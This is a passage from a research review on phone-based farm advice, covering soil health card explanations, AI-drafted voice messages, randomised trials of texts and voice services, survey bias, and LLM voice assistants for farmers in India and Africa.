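The agronomist's visit had the largest effects overall, but the recording and the video improved farmers' understanding almost as much. This is encouraging for phone services, because only 6% of Indian farming households in a 2013 survey had received technical advice from an extension worker. Among farmers who could not read, the recording seemed to work best, though its advantage was not statistically significant on every measure.

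Even with an explanation, most of this group could not use the card. Fewer than 4% understood it without one, so at most about a quarter did with one. The share who fully trusted the recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points with the recording or the agronomist, more than the share who understood them. At least a few people therefore seem to have become fully confident in recommendations they could not repeat.

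The conversion sheet may account for much of the improvement among farmers who could read. IDinsight's *Improving Farmer Comprehension of Soil Health Cards* (2020) reports that redesigning the printed card, without adding a recording, raised comprehension from 0.5% to 33%. The result for farmers who could not read is probably a better measure of the spoken explanations' effect, although some of these farmers may have recognised the numbers on the sheet.

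Other features of the experiment could have inflated the gains. Farmers who received an explanation answered the questions twice, while those with only the card answered once. The session lasted at most two hours, so the experiment could not measure what anyone remembered a week later. Most participants already used a phone advice service, and Cole co-founded the organisation that runs it, now called PxD. Farmers also could not ask anyone else for help, as they might at home, so the experiment probably understated how well people cope with the card alone.

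### Trust in high and low doses

Half of the farmers saw a card recommending more fertiliser than people in the area normally use, and half saw one recommending less. PxD's *Supplemental Explanations to Improve Comprehension of and Trust in Soil Health Cards* reports no detectable difference in trust between the two cards. Cole and Sharma wanted to know whether farmers are biased towards believing that more fertiliser is always better, and this result counts against a strong bias.

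This result does not show that the farmers were good at judging advice. Both recommendations were plausible for soils in the area, so nobody had the chance to reject a bad one. Farmers who believed anything on an official card would have produced the same result. The card supposedly belonged to a friend or cousin, and the farmers did not have to spend their own money on fertiliser. A small difference could also have gone undetected.

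Farmers may be more sceptical when the advice is for their own fields. IFPRI's *What Happens when Scientists Design Soil Health Cards for Farmers* (2018) describes farmers who accepted recommendations close to their usual practice and dismissed very different ones. In villages in Odisha, the cards recommended almost twice as much urea as people were using. The farmers objected that the soil samples had not come from their own fields. Some also mistook the nitrogen figure for a dose of urea, which is less than half nitrogen, so even a farmer who trusted the card could have applied the wrong amount.

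The real cards may have been unreliable. Cole and Sharma obtained independent soil tests for 293 plots that already had government results. The two sets of nutrient measurements were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.08. The two sets led to the same recommended dose in 39% of cases for nitrogen, 30% for phosphorus and 42% for potash. If the three possible doses were equally common, chance alone would produce agreement in a third of cases.

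The timing and method of sampling may explain part of the mismatch. But when the team happened to test the same plot twice, the results correlated at between 0.42 and 0.67, so the team's measurements were not just random error. A recording that makes a card easier to understand also makes a wrong recommendation easier to follow.

### Messages written and spoken by AI

Recorded explanations take work to produce, especially if each group of farmers needs its own version in its own language. PxD has built PaddyAI, an AI assistant that drafts, translates and records messages from material that agronomists supply. The agronomists check the results. PxD's *AI in Digital Advisory Generation* explains that farmers receive the advice as an ordinary phone call, so they do not need a smartphone or a chatbot.

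PxD's *Paddy AI A/B test 1* describes a trial with 28,796 coffee farmers in Karnataka who already used the Coffee Board's phone service. PxD randomly assigned them to three groups. Each farmer received 11 weekly messages between November 2025 and February 2026. The groups were equally likely to answer the calls but listened for different lengths of time.

| Script | Voice | Share of message heard | Time heard |
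|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 56.7% | 60.4 seconds |
| AI | AI | 54.7% | 54.6 seconds |
| AI | Human | 53.2% | 50.8 seconds |

PxD's preliminary findings showed slightly higher engagement with the AI messages, but the final results showed lower engagement. In a follow-up survey of 4,498 farmers, recall was also 6.3% lower among those who had received AI-written messages. Farmers who remembered the messages understood them about equally well whether or not AI had written them.

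The synthetic voice does not seem to have been the problem. Farmers listened slightly longer to the AI voice than to the human voice when both read the same AI script, and most of those interviewed did not notice the difference until the interviewers asked about it. But no group heard a human script in an AI voice, so the trial cannot show how well that combination would work.

PxD describes the AI scripts as longer in its summary, but reports in its detailed results that they were 10 to 13 seconds shorter than the human ones, which averaged 107 seconds. The listening times fit the detailed results, since 53.2% of a 95-second message is about 51 seconds. Much of the drop in listening time would then come from the messages being shorter. For the two or three messages that were about the same length in every group, listening hardly differed.

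Missing content is a greater concern. PxD found that the AI scripts sometimes left out recommended actions or technical details. A farmer could understand everything in such a message and still not know how much fertiliser to apply. An agronomist could guard against this by listing the action, dose and date each message must contain and checking the script against the list before the call goes out.

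The trial also did not test the main reason for using AI, which is to write many versions of a message. PxD hopes to go from writing for tens of groups of farmers to writing for thousands, with messages that reflect local weather or farm size. More personal advice could easily make up for a two-point drop in listening, but PxD has not tested this yet. It has also registered a trial comparing conversational and instructional messages.

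### The limits of recorded speech

People can skip to the number they need in a text message, but they have to wait for it in a recording. Coffee farmers heard little more than half of the average message, even when a person had written and recorded it. If the instruction comes in the last 20 seconds, many people will hang up before they hear it. The message should therefore begin with the action and then give the reasons.

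Spoken information is also hard to remember. The Pakistani health project first tried reading its printed brochures aloud over the phone. According to the National Academies, health workers preferred this to print but could not easily absorb long passages, so the team had to make the service more interactive. In one of the recordings that Cole and Sharma used for soil health cards, farmers heard six fertiliser doses per bigha and were asked to multiply each by the area they were sowing, which meant remembering all six numbers.

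A service that knows the size of her field can do this arithmetic for her. It can also limit each message to one action, such as "Buy 30 kilograms of urea before you sow." It would be better to send each remaining instruction when it is due, and leave out anything the farmer does not need that week, than to make six separate calls in a week. Extra calls made the coffee farmers in the earlier forecasting study less likely to answer.

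Replaying a recording helps people who missed a number or had to hand the phone to someone else. The recording can end with "Press 1 to hear this again", and the farmer can call a free phone number to listen again at the shop. A text copy is useful even to some people who cannot read sentences, because they may recognise "30 kg" and can show the message to the shopkeeper.

Other people may overhear a call, particularly on a shared phone or a loudspeaker. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work that found keypads preferable to speech for women and in situations where speaking aloud could raise privacy concerns. A keypad keeps the caller's answers private, but others can still hear the recording. On a line about HIV, for example, the service could open with a neutral greeting and let the user choose when to listen. It should also ask before sending a text copy, because the message may stay on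 a phone that belongs to the user's husband.

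## Whether phone messages change what people do

A farmer can receive a message, understand it and like it without changing how she farms. Evaluations of phone services measure five different outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

| Outcome | Question | Typical measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Did the message get to her? | Texts delivered, calls answered | She hangs up, or her husband takes the call |
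| Comprehension | Does she know what it advised? | Questions about the dose or date | She cannot afford the fertiliser |
| Satisfaction | Does she like the service? | Ratings | She likes it but ignores the advice |
| Changed decisions | Did she act differently because of it? | Purchases or sowing dates, against a control group | The advice is wrong for her field |
| Better results | Did she harvest more, earn more or lose less? | Yields, profits or crop losses, against a control group | An unusual season hides the usual effect |

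India's 2025 monsoon programme reached 38 million farmers, and in the 2024 pilot 90% found the forecasts useful. Neither figure measures whether the messages changed farmers' decisions or improved their results. To measure that, researchers need a comparison with similar farmers who got no messages, because farmers change what they do every year for many other reasons.

### Texts about lime and fertiliser

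*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on whether phone messages change decisions. It combines six randomised trials with about 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. Between 2015 and 2019, a Kenyan public research agency, two non-profits (one of them PxD) and One Acre Fund, which sells farm supplies on credit, sent the farmers text messages. All six programmes recommended agricultural lime, a cheap treatment for acidic soil that few of the farmers had tried. Four also recommended particular fertilisers.

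For their main results, the researchers measured what farmers bought by counting orders placed with One Acre Fund or discount coupons redeemed at local shops. Farmers in both the treated and control groups could use the coupons. Receiving texts multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29).

The 22% increase is in the odds of following the advice, not in the share of farmers who follow it. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 10 farmers in 100 would follow the advice without any texts, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 0.136, and dividing that by 1.136 converts it back to a share of 11.9%. The texts therefore add 1.9 percentage points in this example.

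Between 4% and 32% of farmers in the trials' control groups followed the advice on lime. Within that range, the same odds ratio means a larger percentage-point increase where more farmers already follow the advice.

| Follow the advice without texts | Follow it with texts | Extra farmers per 1,000 texted |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8% | 8 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 19 |
| 32% | 36.5% | 45 |

Fabregas and colleagues estimate the average increase at about 2 percentage points, so roughly one farmer in 50 acted differently because of the texts. This average includes people who never read them. In the four trials with follow-up surveys, between 54% and 92% of farmers remembered getting farming information by text.

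Such a small effect can still be worth paying for. Three texts at one cent each cost $0.03 per farmer, or about $1.50 for each extra farmer who tries lime. The researchers estimate that field days, where farmers visit demonstration plots, cost $38 or more per extra farmer. They also estimate that texts about lime and fertiliser could return up to 46 times their cost in a very large programme. But that figure leaves out the programme's fixed costs, and its yield gains come from separate crop experiments rather than the texted farmers' harvests, which the trials did not measure.

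### Repetition, detail and fewer steps

Two of the One Acre Fund programmes randomly varied the number of texts each farmer got, from one to five. On average, each extra text raised the odds of buying lime by 3% in Kenya and 5% in Rwanda, or by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The gain came from the second text, with no detectable benefit from a third, fourth or fifth.

The effect on lime purchases had largely faded by the next season, when the odds ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.18). Among farmers who got texts again that season, the odds ratio was 1.29. Farmers who had already heard of lime responded about as much as those who had not. The texts therefore seem to have worked partly as reminders, so a service that stops after one successful season may lose most of its effect.

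More detailed texts did not detectably increase lime purchases. In one trial, some farmers got texts with the acidity of soils in their area and how much lime to use. They learned more about lime than farmers who got general texts, but were no more likely to buy it. Adding a phone call from a field officer also raised awareness of lime but did not detectably change purchases. When farmers had to ask for the call, only 13% did. Messages that stressed urgency or compared the farmer with her neighbours did about as well as plain ones.

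These trials provide little evidence about people who cannot read. The effect did not differ detectably with education, but in the three trials that recorded schooling, between 53% and 71% of farmers had finished primary school. The trial in Rwanda suggests that advice can pass between people. In farmer groups where only some members got texts, the other members were slightly more likely to buy lime than farmers in groups with no texts. There were also signs of an effect on members without phones. Both effects were under half a percentage point and depended on the statistical model.

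Designers can also make a message easier to act on. PxD's *The Effect of Message Phrasing and Timing* describes a 2019 trial with 40,000 users of a Kenyan government text service. The service had a tool that asked farmers about damage from fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, and gave advice based on their answers. As of July 2019, 22% of users had opened the tool, and fewer than 9% of those, or under 2% of all users, had finished.

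Half of the farmers got an invitation to text CHECK to a five-digit number. The other half were asked whether they were ready to assess the damage and could reply A for yes or B for no. The simpler message raised both the response rate, by 2 percentage points, and the share who finished.

Besides the difference in the number of steps, the simpler message warned farmers that they would need to go to their field, so those who answered yes may have been more ready to finish. If PxD counted "no" as a response, the gain in useful responses was smaller than the reported gain. The trial measured only use of the tool, so it cannot show whether farmers found more caterpillars or saved more maize.

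### Voice services in Gujarat and Odisha

Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, evaluated Avaaj Otalo, the Gujarat phone service on which researchers had earlier compared keypad and speech input. They assigned 1,200 cotton-growing households to three equal groups. One got free access to the service, another got access plus a yearly session with an adviser, and the third got neither.

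Over two years, nearly 90% of farmers with access to the service called in, 40% asked a question, and the average household spent almost seven hours using it. Their trust in phone advice rose from nearly 0 to more than 6 on a 10-point scale. But they were willing to pay only about $2 for nine months of the service, which cost $7 to provide.

The evidence that farmers changed their decisions is weaker. An index of recommended inputs for cotton rose by 0.13 standard deviations, and farmers spent more on seed and irrigation. But the results for inputs were no longer statistically significant after Cole and Fernando corrected for testing many outcomes. They found no systematic gain in yields or profits, though they acknowledge that the study was probably too small to detect a modest one.

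A larger study in the state of Odisha, *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), found better results. It evaluated Ama Krushi, a free voice service that PxD developed with the state government. The service sends weekly recorded advice and has a hotline for questions. The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers who were interested in phone advice and invited a random half to register. Follow-up surveys covered the 5,204 who joined first.

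Of the 52 calls in the first season, the average farmer with access answered 55% and heard most of the message in 24%, or about a dozen. Use of recommended practices rose by roughly 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the year and the set of practices. Over the two seasons, rice harvests were 4.1% larger than in the control group (about 100 kilograms per farmer), and yields per hectare were 1.7% higher. Part of the extra harvest came from farmers with low yields, who planted more land.

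The service also seems to have prevented some losses. In the second year, 21% of farmers in the control group lost more than half of their rice. The service reduced this risk by 9.6%, or about 2 percentage points. The benefits varied greatly with the weather.

| Weather | Farmers affected | Effect of the service in affected areas |
|---|---|---|
| Excess rain, 2021 | 30% | Harvest about 9% larger |
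| Cyclone at harvest, 2021 | 46% | Smaller gains, not statistically significant |
| Scarce rain, 2022 | 33% | Severe crop loss 21% less likely |
| River flooding, 2022 | 17% | Close to zero |

This pattern fits the advice the service could give. It told farmers to delay sowing until enough rain had fallen, recommended seed that tolerates drought or flooding, and explained when to reapply fertiliser after a downpour. It had no advance information about the river flood, and farmers can do very little once their fields are underwater. But the researchers had not designed the study to compare types of weather, and several of the differences were too uncertain to rely on.

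Only 4% of farmers with access to Ama Krushi recorded a question in the first season. But when many callers reported the same pest or problem, the service sent advice about it to all farmers in the area. A few confident users could therefore improve the messages for people who would never have used the hotline.

The effect on profits is unclear, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1,493 rupees to a gain of 2,146. The profit gains that the Innovation Commission cites for a phone service in Odisha seem to come from this evaluation, so they are just as uncertain. In *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, a column that PxD sponsored, Cole and Harigaya (2025) estimate $9 to $15 in farm profits for every $1 spent. They base this on the areas with excess rain, where the profit estimate was also imprecise. Cole sits on PxD's board, and two of the evaluation's other authors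 work there.

The survey results depend on farmers' reports of their own harvests. As a check, Cole and colleagues estimated yields from satellite images of each farmer's main rice plot. The estimates showed a gain in the first year and none in the second, but they were too rough to confirm or rule out an effect as small as the one in the surveys. Their typical error was 1,194 kilograms per hectare, compared with an average yield of 3,227.

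### Surveys of the 2025 monsoon forecasts

According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, the 2025 monsoon forecasts reached 38.8 million farmers, and 31–52% of those surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts.

If these figures were accurate, the effect would be many times that of the texts about lime, but the two are not comparable. The lime trials compared farmers who received texts with a control group, while the monsoon figures rely on farmers' own reports of what influenced them. The rains stalled for more than two weeks that year, so a farmer who saw her field was dry might well have delayed sowing without a forecast, then credited the forecast in the survey.

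The government's figures probably come from phone surveys that PxD describes, which covered Odisha, Bihar and Madhya Pradesh. In the first Odisha round, 70% of the sample were people who had answered and listened to more forecast calls than average the year before. Unless the analysts corrected for this, the Odisha result would overstate how much ordinary recipients responded.

Odisha also provides a randomised comparison of channels. The state's phone system could not call everyone, so the government randomly chose which blocks (administrative areas) would get recorded calls. Farmers in 57 blocks were to get the forecast by voice and SMS, and farmers in 61 blocks by SMS alone, though Harigaya's registration of the trial lists 60 SMS-only blocks. The survey sampled 1,007 farmers in the voice blocks and 1,051 in the SMS-only blocks.

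No results are out yet. PxD lists the study as completed, but Harigaya's registration, last updated in October 2025, listed it as ongoing. The results should show whether adding a call helps farmers remember and use a forecast they could also read, but not whether the forecast itself helped, because both groups were sent it.

### Answers that please the interviewer

Surveys can also overstate how much people use a service. Dell and colleagues found in 2012 that research participants tend to favour whatever they think the interviewer made. Politeness, or the hope that a free service will continue, may lead a farmer to report using a forecast if she thinks the caller works for the forecasting service. In Bihar and Madhya Pradesh, government call centres ran the surveys about the government's own forecasts.

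A control group does not solve this problem, because farmers who received the advice know which answer would please the interviewer and the control group may not. Politeness can therefore create a difference in the groups' answers even if both farmed the same way.

Fabregas and colleagues could check for this because four of their trials had both surveys and purchase records. The odds ratio for lime was about 19% higher in the surveys than in the records. In one trial, some farmers reported using lime although they had not redeemed a coupon. Of those who named the shop where they bought it, 17% named one that had not stocked lime at the time, compared with 9% of other farmers. Some people may have bought lime elsewhere, so the surveys were not necessarily wrong each time. For fertiliser, the surveys did not show larger effects than the records.

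Cole and Fernando used interviewers in Gujarat who did not work for the phone service, and farmers' reports of how much they used the service closely matched its logs. The interviewers also asked about market prices, which the service did not provide. Farmers with access to the service did not report relying more on phones for prices, which they might have done if they were praising phone advice in general. They could still have exaggerated the value of the advice they did get.

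### Why one season's profits can mislead

Measuring harvests or profits avoids some of these problems, but Aitken and colleagues argue that profits from a single season cannot show what a forecast is worth. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and precautions cost each farmer 1,000 rupees but prevent 5,000 rupees of damage if the flood comes. Taking precautions leaves each farmer 3,000 rupees better off on average (0.8 × 5,000 − 1,000), but 1,000 rupees worse off in a season without a flood.

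A trial in that season would never measure this value. Farmers with the forecast would end up 4,000 rupees ahead of the control group if the flood came and 1,000 rupees behind if it did not, in which case the forecast would look harmful. Adding a million farmers would not help, because they would all have the same flood or the same dry season. Researchers would need to combine results from many years and regions.

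The Odisha evaluation shows how much a trial's result can depend on where and when it is run. A trial covering only the villages along the flooded river in 2022 would have found that the service had no effect, and one covering only the areas with excess rain in 2021 would have greatly overstated its average benefit. Cole and Harigaya similarly warn against concluding that advice is useless to farmers who did not benefit in one season.

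Even an average over many years can mislead if it counts only money. A farmer who fears a dry spell might buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. Her average income falls, but she is less likely to lose everything, and she may sensibly prefer that.

Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions. If a farmer understands a forecast and then chooses differently, she must expect the new choice to suit her better. If the forecast is also calibrated and takes account of what she already knew, her expectation is right on average. Under these assumptions, Aitken and colleagues prove that the number of farmers who benefit from a series of forecasts is at least the number expected to change a decision after any one of them. Researchers can estimate this minimum without knowing which decision was best for each farm.

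Decisions are also easier to measure precisely than profits. A farmer mostly controls when she sows, but her profits also depend on pests, prices and illness. Cole and colleagues calculated that they would have needed a survey about ten times larger to measure profits well.

### When a changed decision is a mistake

The argument is sound for farmers who meet its assumptions, but a farmer who trusts a forecast too much may not meet them. Farmer A from the earlier example does better to wait when there is a 30% chance that a crop sown now will fail, and she plans to wait. A calibrated forecast then gives exactly this risk, but she hears only that the rains will probably continue, takes this as a promise, and sows.

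Her changed decision costs her 500 rupees on average, but a researcher who counts changed decisions would record it as a benefit. Her own account would probably not reveal the mistake either, because the rains continue in seven years out of ten, and in those years she would have good reason to tell an interviewer that the forecast had helped her.

The farmer can suffer the same loss even when she understands the message perfectly. If the service gives a 10% chance of failure but crops fail 30% of the time, she will sow when she should wait. Her error is believing a forecast that is not calibrated. She would be right to take the forecast at face value if it were calibrated and took account of what she already knew.

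This seriously limits the use of changed decisions as a test, though it is not a counterexample to the proof. The assumption about understanding is least likely to hold for the users who most need simple messages. In the Karnataka study's comparison group, only 16% of coffee growers interpreted a percentage forecast correctly, although most could tell which of two places was more likely to have rain. Evaluators need to check the forecast's past record and ask farmers what they think the message means. Researchers in the Odisha trial plan to measure how well farmers understand probabilities.

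The direction of a change in behavior is some evidence that people understood a message, but it doesn't show that they understood it fully. Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) cites a study in Pakistan in which farmers with forecasts were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticide when heavy rain was on the way. These farmers evidently understood what the forecast was about, but they might have done the same if they had mistaken a likely storm for a certain one.

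The Telangana trial has the same limitation. Farmers there changed their plans in opposite directions because their initial expectations differed, and they would have done so even if they had believed the forecast without question.

Changed decisions are even weaker evidence of the value of a plain recommendation, which gives the user no probability to weigh. In the areas where the East African programmes recommended lime, 68% of soil tests were below pH 5.5, the usual limit for growing maize. Some farmers who bought lime may therefore not have needed it, but the trials counted them as successes. The mistake would have cost little, since the extra spending was under a dollar per farmer, and test plots showed no significant difference in lime's effect above and below that limit. With a costly pesticide or a medicine, researchers would have to check whether the advice was right for the people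 who followed it.

A better test for over-trust is whether people in different circumstances respond differently to the same forecast. For example, at a 30% risk of crop failure, farmer A should wait and farmer B, who loses more by waiting, should sow. Researchers who ask about seed, savings and irrigation before the season can see whether these two kinds of farmer make different choices. If nearly all of them sow, many are probably treating the forecast as an instruction.

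## AI assistants that answer spoken and typed questions

Most of the services discussed so far give users information chosen for them. An AI assistant answers users' own questions, spoken or typed. It relies on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and writes answers to questions in ordinary language. A farmer with an assistant does not need to read a chart, navigate a menu or listen to a recording meant for her whole district. But she has to decide what to ask and which facts to mention, and if she omits something important, the advice may not suit her farm.

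### How a spoken question becomes a spoken answer

Teams working under the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) programme developed the five services in Kenya and Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025, using the same basic design for all of them. Collis and colleagues illustrate this design with the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who calls a service because the rains are late and asks in Swahili when she should plant.

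| Step | What happens to her question |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | A model turns the recording into Swahili text |
| Translation | A second model turns the Swahili into English |
| Local data | Software recognises a question about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast |
| Retrieval | The system finds planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya |
| Answer | The LLM writes a reply in English, using the forecast and the documents |
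| Translation back | A model turns the reply into Swahili |
| Synthetic speech | A last model turns the Swahili text into a recording, which she hears |

The systems work in English because most good farming manuals are available only in English. The retrieval step gives the developers some control over the advice. Most of the teams had the LLM answer from a collection of documents they had checked, with dozens to more than 100 sources, instead of from what it learned in training. If an answer is wrong, they can look up which passage it came from. Answers can still be unsafe, because the search can find the wrong passage and the LLM can add claims that are in none of the documents.

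In the illustration, the farmer hears her answer 5 to 8 seconds after she finishes speaking. All five teams struggled to consistently deliver spoken answers in under 5 seconds, which is already a long silence on the phone. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under 10 seconds, by running the models inside the country and sending smaller audio files, which implies that its users previously waited about four minutes. Newer LLMs can translate as they answer, and some accept speech directly, so later assistants may need fewer steps.

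### How one wrong word changes the advice

A farmer using one of the Hindi services asked about mushrooms. Hindi speakers may pronounce the word "mushraum", and the system transcribed it as the similar-sounding "machchharon". The translation model correctly translated this as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. The Hindi word for paddy can be spelled "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation models mistranslated some spellings as "money".

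Once the wrong word is in the text, the advice can be useless even if every later step works properly. If the LLM writes a fluent answer about mosquitoes and the synthetic voice reads it clearly to a mushroom grower, she will at least notice that something is wrong. She is less likely to notice if the system confuses two pesticides with similar names, because the answer will still be about spraying and will include a plausible dose. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) gives, as its example of a serious error, a farmer who loses her entire crop because of a wrong pesticide dose.

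The start-up Farm Vaidya built a voice agent for Telugu speakers in southern India, with advice from IFPRI, the food policy institute of the CGIAR research network. An article about the agent, co-written by the head of Farm Vaidya, reports that the open-source speech recognisers the company tried had error rates of 50% or more because of dialect, slang and noise on farms. The company aims to get fewer than 3% of words wrong.

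Suppose the advice depends on three words in a question, naming the crop, the pest and the product. If the speech recogniser gets each one right 97% of the time and errors are independent, all three are correct in 91% of questions. At 50%, all three are correct in one question in eight. The real figures could be worse, because the names of local pests and products are rare in the recordings used to train speech models. Farm Vaidya's staff went from village to village and collected more than 5,000 farming terms that were in no existing dataset.

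Even a good speech recogniser can fail when developers connect it to other models. Three of the AIEP partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers in Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, and trained the best Gikuyu recogniser then available. But the quality fell sharply when they added translation, probably because people write the mark over some Gikuyu vowels in more than one way, and the translation model gave quite different results depending on which mark it received. Developers should test the whole process from spoken question to spoken answer, because good scores for each model separately can be misleading.

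The teams found it relatively easy to support English, Hindi and Swahili, but not Gikuyu and Bhojpuri. For now, voice assistants are likely to work worst for people who speak only a smaller language and cannot read, even though these people have the most to gain from them.

### Three assistants compared

FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, has grown the fastest of the AIEP systems. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) report in *Farmer.Chat* that it started in Kenya in October 2023 and had reached more than 15,000 farmers in four countries. It had 125,000 users by February 2025, according to CGAP's *Beyond the Chat*. Devex's *AI for agriculture* reports over a million downloads a year later. Users can speak or type in more than 15 languages and dialects, or send a photograph of a sick plant.

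FarmerChat began on messaging apps, but Digital Green moved it to a dedicated Android app, partly because new users found it hard to type or record a question. They were more comfortable tapping pictures and videos, and Digital Green hopes they will start asking questions once they trust the service. CGAP adds that low digital literacy limits women's use of FarmerChat even though it accepts voice notes and photos, so Digital Green introduces the app in groups such as women's savings and self-help groups.

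The Telugu agent talks with farmers by mobile phone. In field trials it handled more than 5,000 minutes of conversation in Telugu and Tamil, or about 1,000 calls if the average call lasted five minutes. Babu and Ramadugo give no figures for how many answers were right or how many farmers followed them. They say the company has collected over 30,000 hours of speech in each of 10 languages, but IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) gives 30,000 hours across all 10, which seems more realistic for a start-up.

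Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's phone-based platform, has a voice assistant called Bharati, according to Indian Cooperative's *‘Bharati AI’ Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026). In November 2026 the state of Telangana took steps to offer the platform in Telugu (Andhrajyothy, 2026). The state of Maharashtra runs a separate chatbot with a similar name, MahaVISTAAR. World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that it was downloaded more than 3 million times in a few months. MahaVISTAAR shows users the source of each answer, but the name of a research institute may be of little use to a farmer who cannot read.

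| Assistant | How farmers use it | Scale | Evidence as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat | Smartphone app: voice, text, photos | Over 1 million downloads | User surveys; randomised trials under way |
| Telugu agent | Voice, by mobile phone | 5,000 minutes of test conversations | Developer's account, without outcomes |
| Bharat-VISTAAR | Voice, by phone call | National public service | Official announcements |

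The assistant that requires a smartphone has the most published evidence, while the two that may suit people with low digital literacy better have hardly any.

### What users think of the advice

The AIEP services' average satisfaction score of 60 is a "net promoter score" from a survey by the research company 60 Decibels, which asked users how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. A service would score 60 if 70% of users answered 9 or 10 and 10% answered 6 or less, or if 80% answered 9 or 10 and 20% answered 6 or less.

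The average score of 60 is high compared with other digital farm services in Kenya (26) and Bihar (40), and women gave higher scores than men. But the score only measures whether farmers would recommend the service, and a farmer may recommend one that is free, polite and available at night without knowing whether its advice is right. People who would not recommend it mostly complained that the information was incomplete or not relevant to them. Such complaints would be expected if the assistant had too little information about the farm, although the survey cannot confirm that this was the cause.

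60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* found that most of 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users were new to digital advice and trusted it, but this trust helps them only if the advice is correct. Singh and colleagues report that FarmerChat successfully answered over 75% of queries, though an answer counted as successful can still be wrong for a particular farmer's field. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes early observations from user tests in India and Kenya, in which voice was particularly important for farmers with less education. The full results are not yet available.

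### Randomised trials in progress

No randomised trial has yet reported whether FarmerChat changes what farmers do. In the largest trial, Abate (2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*) plans to compare about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The villages are split equally into four groups, which get FarmerChat, a short video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, both, or neither. The trial runs until March 2027 and measures knowledge, farming practices, harvests and income.

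Farmers in the FarmerChat villages also get help downloading the app and some advice on how to word their questions, so good results there might not carry over to people who install the app by themselves.

A second trial covers 317 villages and about 2,600 households in the Oromia region of Ethiopia, and ends in January 2028. In one group of villages, only the government's extension workers learn to use FarmerChat. In another, they also encourage farmers to use it, and a third group gets neither. The comparison should show whether an assistant works better when an intermediary uses it. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), the trial can reliably detect only increases in farm revenue of about 21% or more. The recorded voice service in Odisha increased rice harvests by 4%, and this trial would probably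 not detect an effect of that size on revenue.

Two further studies answer narrower questions. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a trial in 240 Nigerian villages. Every farmer in the trial can use an AI tool, so it cannot show whether the tool is better than nothing. *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* (J-PAL) describes a Kenyan pilot that combines AI advice with a coordination service for farmers and local agricultural entrepreneurs. Only the full trial that follows will include a group that receives only the advice.

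### Knowing what to ask

LLMs do well when experts ask the questions. Agronomists working with AIEP put together 114 farming questions in English and rated the answers of several LLMs highly, with no significant differences between the models. They also found it hard to write realistic questions with a single right answer. The right amount of fertiliser, for example, depends on the previous crop, what the farmer has already applied and what she can afford. An assistant can take these details into account only if the farmer provides them, either unprompted or in reply to a question.

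A medical experiment shows that ordinary users can get much less help from a capable model than it is able to give. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations. The participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

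| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used an LLM did no better than the control group, partly because they left out relevant information. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. One person whose scenario described gallstones wrote about severe stomach pain after a takeaway but did not say exactly where the pain was, and the LLM suggested indigestion.

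People also missed relevant conditions that the LLMs suggested. GPT-4o, one of the models, named a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but far fewer participants gave one in their final answer. The LLMs typically offered several possibilities, and people had to choose among them without medical knowledge. Roughly half of the total loss in accuracy therefore seems to have come from what people told the LLMs, and the rest from how they used the replies.

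The participants were acting out a scenario and might have described their own pain more fully. But they could read and type, and someone with low literacy who is speaking to a machine for the first time might well omit more. The models date from 2024, but more medical knowledge would not have helped them much with naming conditions, which they already did 95% of the time. A model that asks better questions could help a great deal. Farmers may not get the newest models anyway. According to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future*, FarmerChat uses small, adapted models such as GPT-4o Mini to keep costs down.

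Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a farming case with the same difficulty. A Kenyan farmer sends a chatbot a photo of her maize, and it correctly identifies fall armyworm and recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford. She had not mentioned her budget and had no particular reason to think a question about caterpillars required it.

### Advice that helped stronger businesses more

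*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether open-ended advice improves business results. The researchers randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4-based mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor had no effect on average. Among owners whose businesses were doing well at the start, those given the mentor did about 15% better than those given the guide. Among owners whose businesses were doing badly, they did about 8% worse.

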